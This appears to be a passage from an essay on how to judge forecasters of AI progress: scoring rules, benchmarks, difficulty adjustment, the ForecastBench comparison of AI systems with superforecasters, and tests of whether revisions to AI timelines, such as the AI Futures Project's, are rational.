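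Metaculus' Peer score avoids this problem because it subtracts the other forecasters' average log score instead of dividing by it. Metaculus multiplies the difference by 100, so if three people give 60, 50 and 40 per cent to what happened, their Peer scores are 29, 2 and −31. The score stays proper because forecasters cannot change other people's log scores by misreporting their own beliefs.

Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so the 2016 forecasters and the 2026 forecasters would both average zero within their own group, even if one group had much better judgement. The same forecast can also earn a positive score among beginners and a negative one among professionals. Metaculus explains that its combined forecast tends to have a positive Peer score because it is less noisy and less biased than most of the individual forecasts behind it. Comparing a 2016 forecaster with a survey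 median, and a 2026 forecaster with another individual, would therefore probably give the 2016 forecaster a harder test.

### Choosing a benchmark for AI

Expert consensus is the obvious benchmark for a forecast about AI because it reflects what informed people believed at the time, but it can vary with the wording of a survey. In the 2016 survey, the chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50 or 30 per cent, depending on the wording. Suppose someone else in 2016 said 40 per cent, and HLMI arrives in time. Their Brier score would be 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for the 50 per cent benchmark but better than the 0.49 for the 30 per cent benchmark, so whether they had shown any skill would depend on which wording was used.

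A consensus can also be too confident to serve as a benchmark for a single question. The median respondent gave a 0% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job within ten years. If AI still can't do the job by then, the median forecast will have a perfect Brier score of 0, and calculating a skill score against it would require dividing by zero.

Extending a trend avoids relying on opinion, but someone still has to choose the trend and the scale. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of how well language models predict real events. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger fitted a straight line to the best models' ForecastBench scores and extended it to the superforecasters' score. The line reaches that score in November 2026, with a 95 per cent range from December 2025 to January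 2028.

Five months later, the same rule gave March 2027. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) report in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that it gave May 2027 when the institute applied it to a rescaled version of the same scores. They had no strong evidence that progress was closer to a straight line on one scale than on the other. By July 2026, the institute thought several models had probably reached parity already. This was earlier than all three central dates but within all three ranges.

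A fixed base-rate rule leaves less to choose. One candidate is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has never happened from the number of years in which it could have. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens within the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

If the count starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, the rule gives a 14.1 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years as of 2016, and 12.3 per cent as of 2026. Its median arrival date moves from 2077 to 2097. The rule takes account only of the passage of time, so a forecaster who followed the news could do better in 2026. It is useful for checking whether a forecaster knew anything, but it is a poor estimate of what a well-informed person would have predicted.

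Simple benchmarks can still be hard to beat on ordinary questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared four AI systems with a benchmark that used the market price for questions with a prediction market and the historical frequency of similar events for the rest. Only Murphy's own system was significantly better than the benchmark overall.

### Keeping hindsight out of the benchmark

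A person who builds a 2016 benchmark today knows which trends continued. They might base it on the growth of computing power rather than a survey of experts because they know that larger models succeeded. Hardly anyone in 2016 could have matched such a benchmark, so it would make that year's forecasters look worse than they were.

Later facts can also slip in unnoticed. Murphy tested AI systems on questions whose answers were already public, and set the search engine to return only pages dated before each forecast. Websites can update a page without changing its date, however, and a language model that checked the results afterwards flagged 341 of 2,272 as containing later information. Another model had already removed 320 of the 341, along with 577 results that the checker did not flag. The remaining 21 made up 1.5 per cent of the results the forecasting system received, but they appeared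 in the results for 14 of the 76 questions on which it searched the web. Murphy adds that a series of statistics cut off at the right date may still include revisions made after it.

A language model trained only on old text could in principle supply a benchmark without hindsight. Murphy mentions one called Talkie, whose training data stop in 1930, but considers it too small and too weak at reasoning to forecast reliably.

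The surest protection is to record the benchmark on the issue date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes the ideal test as asking about future events and waiting for the answers, though this can take months or years. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* recommends committing to the whole scoring method before collecting any data, because people who have seen the results can usually find a method that favours the outcome they prefer. For a forecast issued in 2016, this suggests using AI Impacts' survey from that year, with both wordings, rather than a trend selected now.

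### Estimating difficulty and ability together

A benchmark measures how hard a question was for one reference forecaster, but difficulty can also be inferred from everyone's answers. The choice of questions can affect scores far more than the choice of forecaster. In a comparison of seven language models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2 per cent of the variation in Brier scores to the question and 0.5 per cent to the model. Murphy puts the share due to question difficulty at 62 per cent in a different set of forecasts.

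Psychologists developed item response theory to compare students who had answered different test questions. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted it to forecasters who answer at different times. For each forecast, their model is

y = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t) + λθ + error

The terms have these meanings:

- y is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, on a scale that turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into 1 and 98 per cent into 2.
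- t is the number of days left until the question resolves.
- b₀ is how easy the question is when resolution is very far away.
- b₁ is how easy it is on the day it resolves.
- b₂ is how quickly easiness moves from b₀ to b₁ as the date approaches, and is the same for every question.
- θ is the forecaster's ability, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- λ is how much ability helps on this question.
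- The error covers everything else, and its typical size differs between questions.

In an invented example, b₀ is 0, b₁ is 1.5, b₂ is 0.02 and λ is 0.5. The model predicts that a forecaster of average ability will assign a probability of 89 per cent to the right answer ten days before resolution, and that someone one standard deviation above average will assign it 76 per cent 100 days before. The average forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.012 against 0.058, but the model would still give the early forecaster the higher ability estimate.

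Merkle and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts made in the Good Judgment Project between September 2011 and April 2013. They kept the 241 of 1,593 participants who had answered nearly all of 133 two-outcome questions. They deleted 30 per cent of the forecasts at random and predicted the deleted forecasts from the rest. The model explained 43 per cent of the variation in the deleted forecasts, compared with about 15 per cent for a model with only question effects and 5 per cent for one with only forecaster effects. Neither simpler model allowed for time, so some of the improvement must come from the easiness curve. All but one of the questions became easier as resolution approached.

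In another test, Merkle and colleagues estimated some forecasters' ability from ten forecasts each and again from 66 new ones. They repeated this 20 times and calculated the average correlation between the two estimates.

| Measure of ability | Correlation between first and second estimate |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.48 |
| Standardised Brier score, relative to others on the same question | 0.59 |
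| Item response model | 0.73 |

The model's estimate was the most stable measure in all 20 repetitions. However, the repetitions tested only how well each measure predicted itself, and a measure can be stable because it reflects a participant's lasting habit rather than their accuracy. Both model estimates also used the same forecasts from the other participants, which may have raised the correlation between them.

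Such a habit could be a liking for extreme probabilities. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that their ability estimate is not a proper score, and that it rewards correct extreme forecasts while penalising wrong ones only lightly. The reason lies in y. If forecasters believe the chance of an event is p and report q, the expected value of y is

(2p − 1) × probit(q)

where probit is the conversion to the model's scale. For any p above 50 per cent, this keeps rising as q approaches 100 per cent. Someone who believes 60 per cent can expect 0.05 by saying so and 0.47 by saying 99 per cent. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration would worsen their expected result from 0.24 to 0.39.

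Merkle and colleagues found this treatment of extreme forecasts appealing because it favours people who take risks. For AI timelines it is a serious drawback, since one of the main questions about past forecasters is whether they were too confident. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, offer a remedy by connecting an item response model to proper scores while allowing for the time left until resolution. Their results on data from a later US intelligence tournament suggest that such models assess skill better than simpler methods.

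Like time-weighted scores, these models require the time remaining until the event, which nobody can know yet for human-level AI. They also need many forecasts at each distance from the event to estimate how difficulty changes with time. The Good Judgment Project's questions ran for weeks or months, so its data cannot show how much harder a question becomes when the event is 40 years away instead of 30.

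### Bias, information and noise

After adjusting for difficulty, a judge may still want to know why one forecaster did better. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents the BIN model, which divides accuracy into three parts. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecast's variation that correlates with the outcome, and noise is the rest of that variation.

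Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with forecasts of whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. The table adds the expected Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows neither toss | always 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Sees the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss but thinks heads has a 60% chance | 0 or 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Sees one real toss and an unrelated one, and believes both count | 0 or 1 | 0.25 |

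The last forecaster has as much real information as the second but does worse than someone who knows nothing, because treating the unrelated toss as evidence adds 0.125 of noise.

A later issue date mainly gives forecasters more information, so in principle the model could show whether a later group also had less bias or noise. When Satopää and colleagues applied it to the US intelligence tournament, noise reduction contributed most to the benefits of training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the same model to language models trained with different scoring rules. Training with the Brier score improved accuracy most through information, while some other rules added noise that cancelled part of the gain.

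The BIN model cannot show whether forecasters used more information because more existed or because they looked harder for it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) draws a related distinction between how hard information is to obtain and how hard it is to use well. Relevant information is easier to find at a later date, but finding it also takes some skill. The BIN model also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, and it requires forecasts of many events. Satopää and colleagues write that separating bias from noise is arguably impossible for a single event, so the model cannot be applied to HLMI alone.

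### How ForecastBench compares 2024 with 2026

ForecastBench has to compare forecasts with different issue dates every time it updates its rankings. Superforecasters answered its questions once, in July 2024, whereas AI systems face 500 new questions every two weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to make the results comparable with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score:

adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

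Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these, a question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price or the site's combined forecast. The other half come from data series such as share prices. For those, the institute fits a statistical model in which each Brier score is the sum of a question effect and a forecaster effect, and uses the question effect as the difficulty.

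Suppose the average difficulty is 0.08. A forecaster who scores 0.16 on a question where the market scored 0.20 gets an adjusted score of 0.04. Another forecaster, who scores 0.03 on a question where the market scored 0.01, gets 0.10. The adjustment reverses their order because the first forecaster beat the market on a hard question, while the second did worse than the market on an easy one.

In the institute's simulations, the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true accuracy, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. Dominus (2026) reports these figures in *The Copier Line*, which recalculates ForecastBench's results from its published data.

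The rankings now use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always saying 50 per cent scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, but corrected this in March 2026. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute error, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 60 per cent would do best by saying 100 per cent. Murphy notes that this problem shrinks as the number of questions grows.

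In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value means that the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but it does not show that the accuracy is equal. The institute also cautioned that its statistical extrapolation from the 2024 answers becomes less reliable over time.

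### The dispute over the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, had already objected in April that the comparison was extrapolated rather than head-to-head. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that AI developers can now study the sources of the data-series questions, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. After the July announcement, the company complained in *Not So Fast* that the institute was measuring improving AI systems against a two-year-old snapshot of people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in their reputation, but its point about the snapshot is sound, and the institute concedes much of it in its own caveats.

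Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. But Dominus points out that the superforecasters saw market prices too, and that some of them cited these prices in their explanations.

Dominus criticizes the market half of the ranking for giving forecasters credit only when they improve on the market, because the adjustment subtracts the market's score. By August 2026, 442 of 527 entries were significantly worse than the market price, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. ForecastBench also compares forecasters with the market price on the day forecasts are due, while their prompts contain a price from ten days earlier. On 3,175 questions, the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843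 for the older one. The institute replied to Dominus that entrants in this ranking may use tools, so the price on the due date is the right standard for them. That justification is weaker for anyone who relied on the price in the prompt.

The published index is also unsafe to compare across dates. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed and they were still ahead of the market by the same 0.0173 in Brier score. The score fell because the average difficulty, which the formula adds back for every forecaster, rose by 37 per cent as new questions resolved. In August, the AI system Cassi's index was a point higher than the superforecasters', but a reader who compared it with their April index would conclude that Cassi was well behind.

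Subtracting the market's score in full also assumes that a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus estimates that when the market's Brier score rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067, so harder questions would inflate a forecaster's lead. The effect is tiny in this case, where adjusting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changes their lead from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

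Tests on shared questions avoid much of this dispute. Metaculus calculates a head-to-head score from only the questions that both sides answered at about the same time, with zero meaning a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasters scored −20.03 against Metaculus' professional forecasters in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. This supports the institute's conclusion that the gap has nearly closed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) makes the stronger claim that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

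Comparing forecasts only on shared questions can also mislead, because the two sides may share too few. In an early round, one AI system ranked 40th among its rivals but first against the professionals, partly because the professionals had skipped a question on which it did very badly.

### Why unconnected groups cannot be compared

Every method of adjusting for difficulty needs something that connects the two dates. Suppose one group answered questions in 2016 and another answered different questions in 2026, with no one in both groups. As in ForecastBench's statistical model, each Brier score is the sum of the question's difficulty and a forecaster effect, where a lower effect means a better forecaster. Here are two explanations of the same average scores:

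| | 2016 group | 2026 group |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Equally hard questions: difficulty + forecaster effect | 0.15 + 0.05 | 0.15 − 0.05 |
| Harder questions in 2016: difficulty + forecaster effect | 0.27 − 0.07 | 0.15 − 0.05 |

The 2026 forecasters are better in one explanation and the 2016 forecasters in the other. Adding 0.12 to the difficulty of every 2016 question and subtracting 0.12 from the effect of every 2016 forecaster turns one explanation into the other. Each individual score stays the same, so both explanations fit the data equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Collecting more answers within each group would allow more precise comparisons between forecasters from the same year, but it would not determine the size of this shift.

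Merkle and colleagues cite a proof of the conditions for solving the problem in a basic item response model. Roughly, shared questions must connect each person to the others, either directly or through a chain. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and shares no questions with the superforecasters of July 2024, so Bastani and colleagues compare them through other models that answered questions in between. Each extra step in such a chain adds uncertainty.

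### Connecting the dates

People who forecast at both dates provide one way to estimate how question difficulty changed. Suppose someone scored 0.18 in the 2016 group and 0.12 in the 2026 group. If their ability stayed the same, the questions became easier by 0.06, which reduces the later group's lead from 0.10 to 0.04. But if the person's forecasting improved by 0.03, the questions became easier by only 0.03, and the later group's lead is 0.07. Any error in estimating how much the repeat forecasters changed therefore causes an equal error in the estimated lead. Using many of them, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its repeat panel, reduces the effect of individual luck but not the effect of experience that they all gained.

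A language model has an advantage as a repeat forecaster because it does not change unless its developer changes it. But its knowledge goes out of date, so later questions become harder for it even if they are no harder for anyone else. According to Dominus, ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty once more than a year has passed since the end of its training data.

The market price similarly serves as a common baseline for ForecastBench's market questions from different periods. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 in 2024, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 on later questions. We can conclude from this that the two are about equally good only if we assume the markets were about as accurate in both periods. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI, Cassi's system is better relative to the superforecasters than these margins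 suggest.

Repeating a question is of limited help if different people answer it each time. If one group in 2016 and another in 2026 both forecast whether HLMI will arrive by 2056, the event is the same, but the later group has ten more years of evidence. The question has become easier by an unknown amount, which brings back the same unknown constant. Merkle and colleagues suggest giving new forecasters some practice questions that everyone else has answered. These could make groups recruited years apart comparable, if the answers are equally hard to find at both dates. Nobody can now give such questions to the people who made predictions in the 1960s.

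The remaining option is to run one mechanical rule at each date, using only the data available then. A trend line or a base-rate formula does not improve with practice, so if its score rises, the questions have become easier for that rule. This is also the easiest way to link old forecasts to newer ones, provided that nobody tunes the rule using knowledge of what happened later.

But a benchmark set by a rule reflects only the information the rule uses. Suppose the benchmarks of 0.25 and 0.13 in the opening example both came from the same trend line. By 2026, competent forecasters might also have had test results and reports from AI companies that were not included in the trend line, and with these they could have scored 0.11. Against that benchmark, the later forecaster's skill score falls from 0.08 to −0.09. Their apparent skill against the trend line would have come from knowing what most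 well-informed people already knew.

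## Whether changing a timeline counts against a forecaster

By January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario AI 2027, had moved his median date for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2030. The Guardian reported that he had delayed his timeline, and several other newspapers ran similar stories. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected that the newspapers had misread the change.

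Anyone who follows the evidence will sometimes have to change a forecast, though stories like these present a new date as an admission that the old one was wrong. Rational revisions follow certain rules, so someone judging a forecaster can look for signs of poor updating years before the event happens.

### What today's forecast implies about tomorrow's

The basic rule is the martingale property, which states that today's probability should equal the expected value of tomorrow's:

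p(today) = E[p(tomorrow)]

E stands for the average over everything the forecaster thinks might happen in between. If someone says 60 per cent today but expects, on average, to say 70 per cent next week, they already have reason to say 70 per cent and should do so now.

Contrary to what many people conclude, a rational forecast can be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Gregory Lewis explains why in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. The expected change must be zero, but frequent small moves in one direction can balance rare large moves in the other.

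Lewis imagines someone in January 2022 who gives Emmanuel Macron a 60 per cent chance of re-election as president of France. The evidence so far favours Macron, so the next piece of evidence probably will too. Suppose that good news for Macron would raise the forecast to 63 per cent and bad news would lower it to 54. The average comes to 60 only if good news is twice as likely:

2/3 × 63 + 1/3 × 54 = 60

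The forecaster should therefore expect the next revision to be upwards, but has no reason to raise the forecast yet. Several small rises in a row would be normal.

### Why a median date can keep receding

Forecasts about whether something will happen by a deadline drift for a simpler reason, which is that less time remains each year. The 2016 forecaster with a constant yearly risk and a 40-year median gives the event a 50 per cent chance by 2056. There is a 1.7 per cent chance that it happens in the first year and the forecast rises to 100 per cent. Otherwise, 39 years remain and the forecast falls to 49.1 per cent. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 50 per cent, although the forecaster is 98 per cent sure that the forecast will fall.

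The median date also moves one year later for every year without the event, because the median wait stays at 40 years under constant risk. By 2026 the median date is 2066, although the forecaster has not changed their estimate of the yearly risk.

This passive drift can be faster or slower if the risk is not constant. Someone who thinks the event is equally likely at any time in the next 20 years, and certain to happen by then, has a median of ten years. After a year without the event, the median date moves only six months later, because the risk rises as the end of the period approaches. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a long wait is evidence that the risk is low, so the median date for human-level AI moves two years later for every year that passes without it.

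A judge who has the whole forecast curve can calculate the drift exactly. If F(c) is the probability that the old forecast gave to arrival by today, the new median is the date by which the old forecast reached a probability of

0.5 + F(c)/2

For example, if a forecaster gave a 10 per cent chance of arrival by now and it hasn't happened, passive drift moves their median to the date by which they originally gave a 55 per cent chance.

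The martingale property holds for probabilities and mean dates, but not for medians. In the 40-year example, next year the forecaster will either have a median of 2057 or know that the event has happened. Weighted by probability, 2057 and the date of the event average about 2056.3. So a rational forecaster can expect their median to move later, even after allowing for the chance of an early arrival.

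### Whether one revision predicts the next

If the expected value of the next revision is always zero, past revisions should not help predict it. Nordhaus (1987) used this as a test in *Forecasting Efficiency*. Suppose an analyst who raises an oil price forecast by $2 usually raises it by another $1 a month later. The analyst can foresee the second increase, and so should raise the forecast by $3 immediately.

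Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of the 51 tests. We would expect this pattern from people who take in news too slowly.

The test can mislead when applied to AI timelines because, until the event happens, a reviewer sees only histories in which it has not happened. In the 40-year example, the forecast for 2056 falls every year, so every revision points in the same direction and the forecaster looks slow to update. The record includes no year in which the event happened and the forecast jumped to 100 per cent. The reviewer can reduce this problem by subtracting the passive drift from each revision and testing what is left.

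### How far a forecast should move

Another test compares how much forecasters change their minds with how much they seem to learn. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p), which is also the expected Brier score of an ideal forecaster. They measure movement by adding up the squares of all the changes in the forecast. For a rational forecaster,

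expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

The proof takes one line. If the forecast moves from p to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The martingale property makes the expected value of q equal to p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts whether both will land heads. The forecast starts at 25 per cent, so the initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. After the second toss, no uncertainty remains, so the movement should average 3/16 as well.

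| Tosses | Forecast of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely, and the average movement across them is 3/16. If the person overreacted and said 75 per cent after a first head, the average would rise to 5/16. If they reacted half as much as they should to the first toss, it would fall to 2.5/16. But if they ignored the first toss and waited for the second, it would be 3/16 again. The test can therefore detect people who react too much or too little to news, but not those who ignore it completely.

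Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters in the US intelligence tournament, who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' movement was 20 per cent greater than their reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable habit. In prices from the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid fluctuations.

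Nordhaus' forecasters seem to have reacted too little and the tournament's forecasters too much. The two groups were different people predicting different things, and the tests also detect different faults. Augenblick and Rabin's test detects a tendency to drift back towards 50 per cent. Forecasters who always moved from 50 to 75 per cent would break the martingale property, but this test would not detect it, because their movement would match their reduction in uncertainty.

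In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues compared how forecasters in the same tournament updated with how accurate they were. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while less skilled ones tended to re-enter their first forecast or make rare, large revisions. Atanasov and colleagues suggest using these habits to identify good forecasters before their questions resolve, and they mention disruptive technologies as a case where this would help. However, the people who made small changes owed their advantage to better initial forecasts. A small revision may mean that there was little to correct, in which case a poor forecaster would gain nothing by imitating it.

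These tests also need a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin advise using theirs only when the total movement is at least 3. Changing a probability by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so reaching 3 would take 300 such changes. A single forecast can fail the test only if it swings wildly. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50 per cent has at most a 5 per cent chance of total movement above 2.07, and they suspect that the true cutoff is about 1.31. A single forecast can't fail for moving too little, because the forecaster may not have received any news that justified a change.

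### What a series of median years can show

AI forecasters often publish only a date. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values can't show by itself that a forecaster is irrational, because for any such series, there is some situation in which a rational person would be almost certain to produce it. In their example, an expected value swings repeatedly between 0.01 and 0.99. Those swings are enormous if the quantity can only be 0 or 1, but trivial if it can be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000.

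To judge the swings in a forecast, a reviewer needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was. For expected values, the average movement should equal the average fall in variance, a measure of how spread out the forecast is. Someone who publishes only "2035" doesn't give the variance.

Arrival dates differ slightly from this example because AI cannot arrive in the past, which limits how far a rational forecaster's mean date is likely to rise. If the mean wait is ten years, the chance that later news ever raises it to 40 years, counted from the original forecast date, is at most one in four. Medians have no such limit. Suppose a forecaster gives a 49 per cent chance of arrival by 2030 and a 51 per cent chance of arrival after 2045. The median is just after 2045. If news raises the first figure to 51 per cent, the median jumps back to about 2030, although the probability has changed by only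 two percentage points. The forecaster could even have been 96 per cent sure beforehand that this jump would happen, provided that the other 4 per cent was the chance of learning that arrival by 2030 was impossible.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked the project to show how its full probability distributions had changed over time. A reviewer could then read off the probability of arrival by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, and apply the tests to that probability.

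### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published more of its revisions than most forecasters have. The table shows median dates from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. By AGI they mean AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The Automated Coder milestone is narrower and is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

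| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | around 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
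| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In 2025 Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast, and newspapers made the delay look about a year longer than it was by comparing his new median with 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, meaning the single most likely one.

If we count a bare year as its midpoint, as the project does, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about 2.5 years later in the nine months between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved about 3.5 years later. If the risk they saw was constant or rising, passive drift can explain at most nine months of either change, so the remaining 1.7 and 2.7 years need another explanation.

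Much of the change came from better modelling. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the project's earlier model. A significant part of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. A careful person could have made at least some of this correction in April 2025, so it counts slightly against the original forecast, though leaving the mistake in place would have been worse. Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes. The earlier model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own forecast was 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown flaws.

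Forecasters can also learn from an expected development not happening. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen fairly strong arguments that AI might progress very fast in 2025. By August, that could have meant AI completing half of the software tasks that take people eight hours. Progress sped up somewhat, but no such jump occurred. Someone who had expected one would have had a reason to change their forecast beyond the gradual shift that comes from AGI not having arrived.

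The 2026 revisions went against the earlier drift toward later dates. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their Automated Coder medians about 18 months earlier. Using new METR measurements of how long a software task AI can complete, they estimated that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would have to manage, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

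Some of the next change may come from a change in the question. In August the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, although some of the forecasters had not done so. Anyone who had allowed for slowdowns would now give an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI.

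*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also gave the range around each median, which is enough to estimate the drift over the following months. Kokotajlo saw a 10 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027, a 50 per cent chance by November 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by April 2030. He therefore saw at most a 10 per cent chance of one by early November 2026. If none had arrived by then, drift would have moved his median no later than the date by which he had originally given a 55 per cent chance. On a straight line between the published points, that date is less than four months after his original median.

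Instead, his dates moved sharply earlier. In August he gave an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, would arrive before 2029. In November he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. His median had moved at least a year earlier in under three months, so news has to account for all of that change and also offset the drift. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single influence was METR's report on the pace of AI progress. They took it to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have been. In August, even the version of their model with Kokotajlo's assumptions had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November.

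A large revision is the right response to evidence that seemed very unlikely. The surprise still counts against the August model, and Lifland and colleagues are looking for what the model got wrong. But the surprise doesn't show that they updated badly in November.

In Kokotajlo's longer record, his median for AGI was 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, then moved out to the end of 2030 before coming back. To judge roughly whether he moved too much, suppose he gave AGI before 2028 a 50 per cent chance in January 2025, 20 per cent a year later and 60 per cent in November 2026. (The project's forecasters gave figures between 35 and 65 per cent that month.) His movement so far would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, equal to his initial uncertainty. The outcome will add another 0.16 if AGI arrives before 2028, or 0.36 if it doesn't. The total would be about twice the average for a rational forecaster,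 but far below the 2.07 needed to reject rationality from one forecast.

Lifland's earlier record looks more like the slow updating that Nordhaus found. His AGI median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone in the same direction only one time in 16, and passive drift should have pushed the dates later. In 2021 he deliberately gave less weight to the views of people in AI safety, because he thought the field attracted people with short timelines. He may have kept doing this for too long, but his medians alone aren't enough to prove this, and the run of earlier dates ended in July 2025, when he moved to 2033.

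Forecasters sometimes revise a timeline because they have thought about it more, not because of news or the passage of time. One commenter on the April update gave early 2031 as a median for the full automation of AI research, but later reported somewhat longer timelines after thinking more carefully. The commenter also said these views were not very stable on reflection. If published forecasts contain much of this noise, they will move too much even when the forecaster reacts sensibly to news.

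### When many forecasters move together

Other forecasters have revised their dates in a similar pattern. In a chart of AGI forecasts by people who had each published at least two, most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 several moved them later, including Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community, while only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier across the year. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The chart is approximate because its compiler rounded the dates on which forecasts were issued and treated somewhat different definitions of AGI as the same.

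The compiler took the recent run of changes as a reason to expect more in the same direction, and therefore to change the forecast now. Changing it now is justified only if the average expected change is towards an earlier date. A forecaster may think a move to an earlier date is more likely but also see a smaller chance of a much larger delay, so the average change could be zero or towards a later date. The changes in 2023 and 2024 would also have been a poor guide to 2025.

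*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people reconsidered their timelines in November 2026 in response to a METR report. Because they all reacted to the same report, we learn little more from them about whether forecasts move predictably than we would from one forecaster.

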